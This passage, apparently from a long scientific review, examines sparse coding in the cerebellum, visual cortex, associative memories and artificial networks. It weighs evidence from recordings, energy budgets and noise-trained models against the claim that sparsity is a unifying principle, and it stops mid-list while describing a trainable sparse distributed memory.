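In a sparse code, learning about one input has little effect on others. This is ideal for arbitrary categories, because the right answer for one pattern doesn't help predict the right answer for another. Learning spreads further in a dense code, which is useful for movement. When an arm moves a little further to the left, most of what the cerebellum has learned about the previous position still applies, so a code that represents the two positions as unrelated wastes that experience. A dense code also makes unrelated inputs overlap heavily, but this does less harm than it would in SDM, because an output that learns from its errors can compensate for a constant background.

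Xie and colleagues found that sparse activity was best for learning random categories, as Marr and Albus had thought, but that much denser activity was best for learning smooth functions, and the smoother the function, the denser the best code. They found a similar contrast in more realistic tasks, such as classifying odours and predicting the movement of a two-jointed arm. This fits the biological evidence fairly well. Flies have to assign meanings to distinct smells, and their Kenyon cells are sparsely active. The mice and fish in the 2017 studies were making or preparing movements, and their granule cells seemed to be more densely active. But the animals, circuits and methods also differ, so the model doesn't prove that the tasks explain the difference between the recordings.

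Noise also limits sparseness. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that expanding a code helps classification, but making it too sparse amplifies random variation in the input. Brunel and colleagues report that, for random connections, the best share of active cells is of the order of 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of cells in the expanded layer. For the 150,000 granule cells that contact one Purkinje cell, that is about 0.3%. This result applies to classification, so it agrees with Marr and Albus without contradicting Xie and colleagues.

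Bricken's claim that sparsity is a unifying principle therefore needs qualifying. Brains and artificial networks may share the strategy of expanding an input into many units and reading out a weighted sum, but the best number of active units depends on what they have to learn. Sparse activity helps a circuit keep arbitrary associations apart, but a circuit with the same wiring should have denser activity if it has to learn a smooth function. Researchers could test this by recording the same granule cells while an animal learns both kinds of task, and checking whether inhibition allows more of them to fire when the animal is learning a smooth function.

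## Sparse coding of images and the evidence from visual cortex

In theories of the cerebellum, a granule cell's wiring largely determines which inputs excite it. Theories of the visual cortex give experience a larger role. They propose that the network learns a dictionary of patterns that occur often in natural scenes, with a few active neurons representing each image as a sum of their patterns. This is called sparse coding. The theory has an explicit objective, so researchers can calculate how the units should respond to images and compare them with real neurons.

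### The objective and the two steps of learning

The classic version dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to photographs. They treated a small patch of an image as a vector *x* and approximated it by a weighted sum of dictionary vectors φ. The weights *a*, called coefficients, are the code for that patch. Apart from constants, the code and the dictionary should together minimise

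$$E = \frac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i\varphi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the absolute value |*a*| and log(1 + *a*²), and got similar results.

These penalties favour activity concentrated in a few coefficients. If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, it is 1 for a single coefficient of 1 and 1.42 for two coefficients of 0.71. A sum-of-squares penalty would be about 1 for both codes.

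Learning alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the coefficients that minimise *E* for each patch.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and move each dictionary vector slightly towards the part of the patch that the code missed, in proportion to its coefficient.

The second step changes only the vectors used in the description, so units come to specialise. The algorithm must also control the length of the vectors. Otherwise it could double every vector and halve every coefficient, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

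### Filters learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained 192 dictionary vectors on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to balance coarse and fine detail and to remove the finest detail. The dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the learned vectors looked like short edges, with a light bar beside a dark one at a particular position, angle and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to similar patterns. The match was reasonable but not exact. The learned vectors had a spatial-frequency bandwidth of about 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

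The penalty was essential to this result. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which did not resemble known cortical cells. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relationship among many pixels.

Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. Whether data determine the dictionary uniquely is a separate mathematical question. It is important in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), which applies sparse coding to the activity of artificial networks.

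The filters show that sparse coding is sufficient to produce cells like those in V1, but not that the cortex uses it. Olshausen and Field noted that several related algorithms could probably produce the same filters, and Bricken later obtained similar ones by training networks on noisy images. Recordings of activity are therefore a better test than the shapes of the filters.

Sparse coding can also explain features of perception. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applied it to natural scenes from five public datasets, represented as simulated responses of the eye's three types of cone. In a model with six dictionary vectors, the vectors aligned with the unique hues, such as a red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Because of the way the model computes its code, the units for opponent colours, such as red and green, were never active together,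 which could explain why nobody sees a reddish green.

### Inference as competition

To find the code for an input, the coefficients can follow the slope of *E* downhill:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \varphi_i\cdot x \;-\; \sum_j (\varphi_i\cdot\varphi_j)\,a_j \;-\; \lambda S'(a_i)$$

The first term excites each unit according to how well its vector matches the input. The second inhibits the unit according to how active the other units are and how much their vectors overlap with its own. It also limits the growth of the unit's own activity. The last term comes from the sparsity penalty and pushes small coefficients to zero or close to it.

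Suppose the dictionary has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (0.8, 0.6), the same as the second vector. Simple matching takes the dot product of the input with each vector and gives activities of 0.8 and 1. Both units respond strongly, although the second alone describes the input perfectly. Weighting the two vectors by these activities and adding them gives (1.6, 0.6), whose first entry is twice as large as it should be.

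The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, implements this competition as a circuit. Each unit has an internal excitation, and its output is the amount by which that excitation exceeds the threshold λ, or zero if it doesn't. An active unit inhibits each other unit in proportion to its own output and the overlap between their vectors. The table shows the outputs for λ = 0.1 when each unit moves halfway towards its current target at every step.

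| Step | Output of unit 1, vector (1, 0) | Output of unit 2, vector (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Final | 0 | 0.90 |

Both units respond at first, but the second gradually silences the first. The penalty reduces the second unit's output from 1 to 0.9. At the end, the first unit receives 0.8 of excitation and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of inhibition, and the remaining 0.08 is below the threshold.

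In this example, minimising the error alone would have selected the same unit, because only one combination of the two vectors reproduces the input exactly. The penalty determines the choice when the dictionary is overcomplete. With a third vector, (0, 1), the input also equals 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the third. That combination has a total activity of 1.4, compared with 1 for the second vector alone, so the absolute-value penalty selects the second vector. A penalty on squares would spread the activity over all three units, with coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

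Because of this competition, a neuron's response depends on what else is in the image. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), drew attention to this effect of overlapping dictionary vectors. A pattern that strongly excites a neuron on its own may excite it less when the surrounding image excites competing neurons more.

Inhibitory neurons could implement such competition. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) presents a spiking model of V1 that learns a sparse code and a balance between excitation and inhibition. The model shows that a fairly realistic circuit can learn both, but not that the cortex does.

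### Recordings that show sparse responses

In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant tested how stimuli outside a neuron's receptive field, the region in which a stimulus can make it fire, affect its response. They recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques while showing movies that imitated what the eye receives as it moves across a scene. Some movies covered only the neuron's receptive field, and others covered an area up to four times as wide.

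| Width of the movie, in receptive fields | Average lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis of the pooled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Kurtosis is higher when most responses are close to zero and a few are very large. The wider movies also made pairs of neurons respond less similarly. When the surroundings changed a response, they suppressed it about 4.5 times as often as they enhanced it, as expected if neurons compete.

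In 22 neurons, artificial sequences of gratings produced about as much sparseness as the natural movies, so the results do not show that V1 is specifically adapted to natural scenes. Part of the sparseness came from brief bursts after each simulated eye movement. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each pause between eye movements, sparseness fell to 23% for the narrowest movies and 45% for the widest. They also estimated the population's sparseness by pooling cells, including many recorded at different times.

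In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018), Tang and colleagues avoided the pooling by imaging about a thousand neurons at once in each of two awake macaques. They showed each animal 2,250 natural images and, for each image, counted the neurons that responded at more than half of their own maximum. On average, only 6 of 1,225 neurons (0.49%) did so in one animal and 4.1 of 982 (0.42%) in the other.

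These percentages exclude neurons that respond only weakly. A neuron firing at 40% of its maximum isn't counted, and the maximum depends on which images the experimenters show. Tang and colleagues examined the weaker responses by training a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images an animal was seeing. Using all the responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time in one animal and 38% in the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image, it was right 28% and 21% of the time.

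A very small group of neurons therefore carries about half of the decodable information. But the decoder needed the strongest 40% of responses in one animal and 30% in the other to reach 99% of its full accuracy. V1 has a sparse set of strong responses and a much denser set of weak ones, and whether the whole code counts as sparse depends on how much later brain areas use the weak ones.

### Does the cortex try to be sparse?

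A population can respond sparsely because its neurons are selective, without any process that minimizes activity. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser looked for such a process by testing two predictions from their sparse coding model. In the model, activity became sparser with learning and less sparse when they weakened the connections through which units compete.

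To test the first prediction, they recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets of different ages, from eye opening at about 30 days to adulthood, while the animals watched a movie. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. To test the second, they recorded from three adult rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. Anaesthesia disrupts signals between cortical neurons more than it disrupts input from the eyes, so it should have weakened the competition and made activity less sparse, but activity became sparser.

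Anaesthesia also lowers overall firing rates, which can make activity look sparser. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because uniform changes in firing rate do not affect one of the three measures, and that measure rose as well. A more serious limitation is that each electrode recorded several neurons at once, so the results describe small groups of cells.

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) challenged the first prediction. In its model, spiking neurons adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate and learn to inhibit one another. If the simulation starts with high thresholds and strong inhibition, activity is sparser than the target at first and becomes denser as the network learns, but activity becomes sparser if the simulation starts with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both simulations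 end with realistic filters and similar sparseness. Olshausen and Field's original model also became less sparse during learning when its dictionary vectors started out very short.

The ferret results therefore do not rule out sparse coding. But if sparseness may either rise or fall during development, measuring the change is a weak test of the theory unless researchers also know the starting point. The rat results remain the stronger evidence against a process that actively makes awake cortex sparser, because the rats were already adults and the starting point cannot explain their results.

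Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, object more broadly, arguing that sparse codes generalise poorly, that sparseness is a doubtful measure and that the experimental support for sparse coding is questionable. They add that silent synapses and inhibitory cells can provide the fast learning and large memory that others attribute to sparse coding. In a statement from Lund University, Jörntell went further, saying that the findings of a sparse coding mechanism in the brain were wrong. The published argument supports the milder claim that the evidence is questionable. Its point about generalisation agrees with what Xie and colleagues calculated for the cerebellum, but it doesn't refute the measured sparseness of strong V1 responses.

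More recent recordings suggest that the cortex contains both sparse and dense neurons. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded spikes from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used the networks to estimate how the better-predicted neurons would respond to 1.2 million images. In both areas, the neurons ranged continuously from very selective to broadly responsive, with a similar range in mice.

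The broadly responsive neurons tended to fire steadily even when the screen was grey. Many fired more for one visual feature and less for another, so a low firing rate also carried information. In the usual picture of sparse coding, by contrast, silence indicates only that a neuron's feature is absent. Negative coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model could correspond to reduced firing, but they represent the same pattern with light and dark reversed, whereas the features that raise and lower these neurons' firing are distinct.

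Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues. They imaged almost every neuron in one thin layer near the surface, while Karantzas and colleagues used electrodes that ran through the depth of the cortex. Electrodes also detect active cells more easily than silent ones. The two teams measured sparseness differently, so their figures are not interchangeable.

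### How many dimensions the responses have

Sparse coding also aims to make units statistically independent, so that each adds information the others don't. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues tested how varied population activity is in awake mice. They divided the responses of large populations of V1 neurons to natural images into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of activity ordered by how much variance each explains. The variance of the *n*th component was proportional to 1/*n*.

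Under that rule, the first 10 of 1,000 components would account for 39% of the variance and the other 990 for 61%. If 1,000 units varied independently and equally, any 10 components would account for 1%. The dimensionality of the activity would therefore be high, but far below the maximum. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance fell much more slowly than they observed, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. They suggest that the cortex balances variety against smoothness.

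*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses better methods for separating signal from noise and finds substantially fewer dimensions than the earlier estimate, because the variance of the later components shrinks faster than 1/*n*. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the variance fell as 1/*n* up to the tenth component and as 1/*n*² after that, the first ten components would account for 76% of the total variance.

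The same paper reports that models of V1 predicted these shared patterns more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons. This weakens the assumption that each neuron is the best place to look for a feature, but it doesn't prove that the patterns are the true units of the code, because combining many noisy neurons should itself make prediction easier. Neither study measures sparseness directly.

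### Learned dictionaries and random addresses

Sparse coding and sparse distributed memory (SDM) both activate a few units for each input, but they choose and use those units differently.

| | Sparse distributed memory | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the units | Random, fixed addresses | A dictionary learned from many inputs |
| Which units respond | Every location within the radius | The units that win a competition |
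| What learning changes | Counters, in a single write | Dictionary vectors, over many small updates |
| What the output is | A stored word | An approximation of the current input |

A learned dictionary reflects the structure of the data, unlike SDM's random addresses, but it takes a long time to train. Keeler's proposal to fit the addresses to the data would bring SDM closer to sparse coding.

SDM and sparse coding use activation rules that have opposite effects on overlap. In the two-vector example, if each vector were the address of a location that responds to any similarity above 0.7, both locations would respond. SDM relies on such overlap to read noisy cues, whereas sparse coding removes the first unit's response as redundant. A competitive circuit may therefore describe the current input with fewer active units but be worse at recognising a slightly altered version of it.

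The outputs of sparse coding and sparse distributed memory (SDM) also serve different purposes. If someone covers half of a face in a photograph, a sparse code describes the visible half and the cover. Sparse coding learns which patterns are common but doesn't store that person's face. An SDM that has stored the face can return the whole face, or a different item stored at the same address, such as a name.

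In both models, each active unit contributes a vector, and the output is the sum of those vectors. Any network with one hidden layer does the same, so this is weak evidence for a common principle. Both may also use expansion, which means having many more units than inputs. According to Tang and colleagues, V1 has at least 200 times as many neurons as it has inputs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. That is similar to the ratio of granule cells to mossy fibres in the human cerebellum. Olshausen and Field's model had only 192 units for 256 pixels, so its filters did not depend on expansion on that scale.

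### Memory capacity for sparse patterns

Sparse coding is more firmly connected to associative memory when it turns images into the patterns that the memory stores. The memory can store more of these sparse patterns than it could of dense ones, and the gain can be calculated.

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described the simplest such memory in 1969. It connects *n* input units to *n* output units through *n*² synapses, which all start switched off. To store a pair of patterns, each with *k* active units, the memory switches on every synapse between an active input and an active output. After *M* random pairs, the share of synapses that are on is

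$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k^2}{n^2}\right)^M$$

During recall, an output unit becomes active only if it has switched-on synapses from all *k* active inputs. The correct units always meet this condition, and each of the other *n* − *k* units meets it by chance with a probability of roughly *pᵏ*. The table shows how many pairs a memory with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can store if an average of one false unit per recall is allowed.

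| Active units | Pairs stored | Bits stored per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 12,300 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 820 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 15 | 0.015 |

The last column is the number of pairs times the information in one output pattern, leaving out the small loss from false units. It peaks near 10 active units, which is about log₂(1,000). Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, credit Günther Palm with the general result that about log₂ *n* active units are best. With fewer active units, each pattern holds too little information, and with more, the synapses fill up too quickly.

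A Hopfield network with 1,000 units can store about 100 dense patterns, which amounts to about 0.1 bits per connection. The sparse memory with 10 active units stores 70 times as many patterns but only about five times as much information, because each sparse pattern contains much less.

In 1988 Tsodyks and Feigelman found a similar gain in networks of the Hopfield type, whose connections can have many different strengths. Let *f* be the share of units active in each pattern. When the network receives a stored pattern, each unit that should be active gets a signal of about *nf*. The other *M* patterns add noise with a variance of about *Mnf*³. If the threshold is close to the signal, the share of silent units that noise activates is roughly e^(−*n*/(2*Mf*)). That share must stay below *f*, or false units would outnumber correct ones. Solving for *M* gives the capacity when *f* is small:

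$$M_{\max} \approx \frac{n}{2f\,\ln(1/f)}$$

With 1% of units active, the formula gives about 10.9 patterns per unit, nearly 80 times the dense Hopfield network's 0.14. The formula describes very large networks with very sparse patterns, so it is only a rough guide for smaller networks.

The gain from sparsity depends on the learning rule. These memories add up changes to connections, or switch connections on, as each pattern arrives. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much a network could store with the best possible connection strengths. With those strengths, the limit for dense patterns rises from 0.14 to 2 patterns per unit, while the limit for very sparse ones stays the same, so the advantage at 1% activity falls to less than ten times. Dense patterns even store more information, at 2 bits per connection compared with about 0.72 for very sparse ones. Hassoun's version of SDM showed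 the same dependence on the learning rule.

All of these formulas assume random patterns that use every unit equally often, but real codes may use some units more than others. If a set of images used only 100 of the 1,000 units on each side of Willshaw's memory, still with 10 active at a time, the capacity would fall from 7,000 pairs to about 100. Ramos and colleagues found this problem in practice when they compared several methods of turning images into sparse binary codes. Methods that preserved the similarities between images tended to use their units unevenly, while methods that used them almost evenly tended to lose the similarities. Only one method, a network of small groups of competing units that learn from local activity, used its units almost evenly and still preserved a meaningful amount of the images' structure, though less than the best of the uneven codes.

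## Why networks become sparse under noise and energy limits

Sparse patterns let a simple memory store more, but this benefit does not explain how a network comes to produce them. If sparsity is a principle that brains and artificial networks share, the same pressure should make both sparse. The oldest proposed pressure is the need to limit the energy that neurons use when they fire. Bricken favours a different one, the need to resist noise. Ordinary training might also silence most units without either pressure.

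### The energy cost of spikes

When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in, and the cell uses energy from a molecule called ATP to pump them out. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that spikes account for 47% of signalling energy in rodents, and the effects of spikes on receiving cells for another 34%. They used this energy budget to predict that at most 15% of neurons should be active at once. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* cites the 15% as an estimate of how many neurons fire at any given time, but the figure is a prediction about efficient codes rather than a measurement.

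A silent brain would be the cheapest, so an energy limit implies a particular level of activity only if the neurons also have to carry information. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, showed that the codes with the largest capacity are generally not the best ones once energy counts. Suppose a share *p* of neurons is active in each time window. Each neuron can then carry at most *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) units of information, which is highest when half the neurons are active. If a resting neuron costs one unit of energy and an active one costs *r* more, the information per unit of energy is

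$$\frac{H(p)}{1 + rp}, \qquad \text{which is highest when } p = (1-p)^{1+r}$$

If activity takes no extra energy, the best share is 50%. It falls to about 16% when *r* is 10 and to 3.3% when *r* is 100.

In *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated *r* from physiological data. They estimated that a spike uses 712 million ATP molecules, and that keeping a neuron and ten supporting glial cells at rest uses 1,362 million per second. Assuming that an active neuron fires three or four times a second, they concluded that 30% to 40% of neurons should be active.

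That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. The next table uses the same energy figures but assumes an active neuron fires once per window. The spike itself accounts for 384 million of the 712 million ATP, but a later estimate by Howarth and colleagues, reported in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, lowers that part to 119 million. The last column uses this later estimate.

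| Time window | *r*, original cost | Best share active, original cost | Best share active, revised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 5.2 | 22% | 27% |
| 10 milliseconds | 52 | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 1 millisecond | 520 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The energy argument therefore predicts low firing rates more clearly than any particular share of active neurons. Published estimates of that share also depend on how much energy a spike is assumed to use. Lennie concluded that fewer than 1% of neurons can be substantially active at once, but *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* objects that this calculation used values from cold-blooded animals, whose spikes are less efficient. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* likewise reports that spikes use much less energy than the classic budgets assumed.

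### Why energy does not explain sparsity in artificial networks

The chips that run artificial networks normally multiply whole matrices, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues kept only the 128 most active units in each feed-forward layer of an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5. This made generating each token only about 10% faster, because the hardware handles irregular patterns of zeros poorly.

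Better hardware would not close the gap, because ordinary training minimises prediction error without penalising energy use. Designers have to add that penalty. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalises total activity, which makes enough activations zero for specialised software to skip them. Designers can also build sparsity into the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 per token in each layer. The need to save energy and computation can explain these choices, but not sparsity that appears without designers encouraging it.

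### What noise adds to the training objective

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer, Olshausen and Kreiman added random noise to images and trained autoencoders, networks that rebuild their input, to return the clean versions. The main network had a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and no penalty on activity. They used the 50,000 small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, representing each as either 3,072 raw pixel values or 256 numbers from another network already trained to process images.

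The effect of noise on one hidden unit depends on its pre-activation *z*, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU. Noise with standard deviation σ in every input adds a random amount to *z*, with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. Let η be the resulting change in the unit's activity, *V* the output weights, and *e* the error that the network would make without noise. For one image, the expected squared error is

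$$\sum_i\Big(e_i^2 \;-\; 2e_i\sum_j V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j] \;+\; \sum_j V_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2] \;+\; \sum_{j\ne k} V_{ij}V_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k]\Big)$$

The three terms after *e*² come from the noise, and Bricken and co-authors associate them with large margins, mostly negative pre-activations and specialised weights. The table gives the averages used in the first two terms, calculated for noise in *z* with a standard deviation of 1.

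| Distance of *z* from zero | Average shift in activity | Average squared change, silent unit | Average squared change, active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0058 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

Noise leads most directly to negative pre-activations, because a unit passes on nearly all the noise when its pre-activation is well above zero and almost none when it is well below. The network therefore performs best when it silences every unit it doesn't need for the current image.

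The argument for large margins concerns the average shift. The ReLU cuts off negative values, so noise raises a unit's average activity, especially when *z* is close to zero. A unit avoids this shift if it is clearly off or clearly on. Scaling up all its weights would not help, because the noise would grow by the same factor. However, the squared change favours active units that stay close to zero, as the paper acknowledges. The shift can also reduce the total error if it pushes the output in the right direction, so large margins are the least certain of the three predictions. In the trained networks, most pre-activations were negative, with a long tail of large positive values.

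The last term encourages specialised weights because all the units receive the same noise. For two clearly active units, the average of ηⱼηₖ is σ² times the dot product of their input weights. If the units are exact copies, their errors are identical and together produce four times the squared error of one unit, compared with twice if the errors were independent. Units that respond to different parts of the image avoid this extra error. The changes that noise caused in different units became less correlated after noisy training, but the researchers could not confirm specialisation in the weights themselves with standard measures such as cosine similarity.

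Earlier analyses approximated the effect of noise as a penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. According to Bricken and co-authors, training with that penalty alone produces neither sparse activity nor realistic filters. The approximation loses the effect of the ReLU's threshold, which their derivation keeps.

### What the noisy networks learned

Activity became sparser as the noise increased from σ = 0.05 to σ = 10. The units' biases settled on nearly the same negative value, and their weight vectors on nearly the same length. As a result, about the same number of units responded to every image. Giving all the units one shared bias produced almost identical results. The paper compares this bias to an inhibitory neuron that lets only the most excited cells fire. The shared bias also acts much like the activity threshold λ in sparse coding.

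When trained on raw pixels, many units learned edge filters like Olshausen and Field's, most clearly at σ between 0.3 and 1.5. Others learned centre-surround filters, which respond to a spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings, as many cells in the retina do. Networks trained with an activity penalty and no noise learned edge filters but no centre-surround filters. The comparison with real cells was only by eye.

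Most of the sparsity remained when the researchers gradually removed the noise. In networks that classified the images, 66% of units were active after training without noise, 55% after training at σ = 0.1, and 45% after training at σ = 0.3. Accuracy was 93.4% without noise and 94.3% at both noise levels.

They also trained small three-layer versions of GPT-2, adding noise before each feed-forward layer for the first 200,000 steps. The next table shows the results after 1.7 million steps.

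| Noise in early training (σ) | Units active, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 18% | 30% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 5.6% | 19% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 14% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

Moderate noise made the transformers much sparser without reducing accuracy. In AlexNet, an older image network, however, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to between 54% and 65% and did not recover once the noise was gone. In some deeper networks, the apparent sparsity came from dead units, which never respond to anything and so effectively leave a smaller, denser network.

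Noise does not always make a network sparse. With plain stochastic gradient descent and either large batches or small steps, networks trained on the 256-number inputs kept about half their units active and reached the same training loss as the sparse networks. On raw pixels, every training method led to sparse activity. The activation function also matters, because noise can push a ReLU unit into a silent region where small input changes have no effect, while a sigmoid unit can also escape the noise by staying fully on.

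### Sparsity from ordinary training

The GPT-2 models without added noise already had fewer than a third of their units active. Li and colleagues had found far sparser activity in ordinary transformers. In T5-Base, which has 3,072 ReLU units in each feed-forward layer, about 50% were active before training, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12%. A vision transformer averaged 6.3%.

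In the layer that Li and colleagues examined most closely, about 93.5% of units responded to fewer than a tenth of the tokens, but every unit responded to some, so dead units did not cause the sparsity. Larger models had a smaller share of active units, although wider layers had more active units in total.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the sparsity by removing structure from the vision transformer's training data. When they used random labels, or images of random pixels, each layer had fewer than 10% of its units active. When they used an endless supply of random images and labels, which the model could never memorise, the share rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers. Meaningful data and the ability to fit it therefore affect how sparse the network is, but sparsity requires neither.

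Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity begins with the first steps of training. If the output is the sum of each unit's activity *aᵢ* times its output vector *vᵢ*, and the target is *y*, the slope of half the squared error with respect to one activity is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = a_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\ne i} a_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j) - v_i\cdot y$$

Before training, the output vectors are random, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive for any active unit, so training tends to reduce that unit's activity. Until a unit has learned something useful, its output is effectively noise, and silencing it reduces the error. The output vectors come to depend on the targets as training proceeds, so the proof covers only the start of training and does not explain why activity stays sparse.

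### Smoother activation functions

Most recent language models use smoother functions such as SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU. These functions rarely produce exact zeros, so counting nonzero activities would make the models look almost completely dense. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how many activities could be set to zero, starting with the smallest, before a model lost more than 1% of its performance.

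In Gemma 3, this share rose from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, where the share was 71% at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it was 52%. These models therefore needed between about a quarter and a half of their hidden activities. The figures depend on the task, and Szatkowski and colleagues regard them as lower limits on sparsity because a more specialised method might remove more.

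These figures aren't directly comparable with T5's 2.7%, because one measure counts tiny ReLU activations as active and the other removes them among the first. Even so, the smoother models seem to be considerably denser, and they perform about as well as ReLU models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* compared ReLU and SiLU models at 1.5 billion parameters and found equal prediction loss, with slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU. A language model evidently doesn't need very sparse activity to perform well.

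### Whether the causes predict the same sparsity

Noise has opposite effects on sparsity in two of the systems Bricken discusses. In the autoencoders, more noise leads to fewer active units. In sparse distributed memory (SDM), the radius that tolerates the noisiest cues activates about 240 times as many neurons as the one that is most reliable for exact cues. Bricken and co-authors acknowledge the contrast and attribute it to the way these memories look up the nearest stored patterns, averaging over more of them when the cue is poor. Resistance to noise therefore does not explain sparsity in all these systems.

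The noise experiments cannot establish why brains are sparse, because networks trained with an explicit activity penalty also develop sparse activity and similar edge filters. The centre-surround filters are better evidence that noise is the cause, because they did not appear with the penalty alone. A stronger test would separately vary an animal's energy supply and the noise in its sensory input, and measure how each affects the share of active neurons.

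Energy limits and noise also produce different kinds of sparsity. Energy limits restrict how many neurons fire, whatever they represent, while training with noise on natural images also shapes what the units respond to. Li and colleagues' networks became sparse even on random pixels with random labels, which have no meaningful features to represent.

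## Sparse activation as protection against forgetting

Sparse activity may also protect what a network has already learned. A network that trains on one task and then on another usually becomes much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. It happens because both tasks share the same weights, and training on the second task adjusts them only to reduce errors on that task.

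For a network with one hidden layer, the damage is easy to calculate. Suppose *h* is the hidden activity, and training takes a step of size η to correct an error *e* in the output for a new input. If only the output weights change, the output for an old input shifts by

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}})\,e$$

Correcting a network's output for a new input also shifts its output for an old one, in proportion to the overlap between the two activity patterns. If each input activates a random 500 of 1,000 on-off units, two inputs share about half their active units, and the old output moves about half as much as the new one. If each input activates only 10 units, the old output moves 1% as much on average. But sparse activation reduces forgetting only if different tasks activate different units.

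### A trainable version of sparse distributed memory

Bricken and colleagues turned sparse distributed memory (SDM) into a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit plays the part of a hard location, with its input weights as the address and its output weights as the counters. Unlike Kanerva's fixed addresses, these addresses change during training. The network differs from an ordinary one in four ways:

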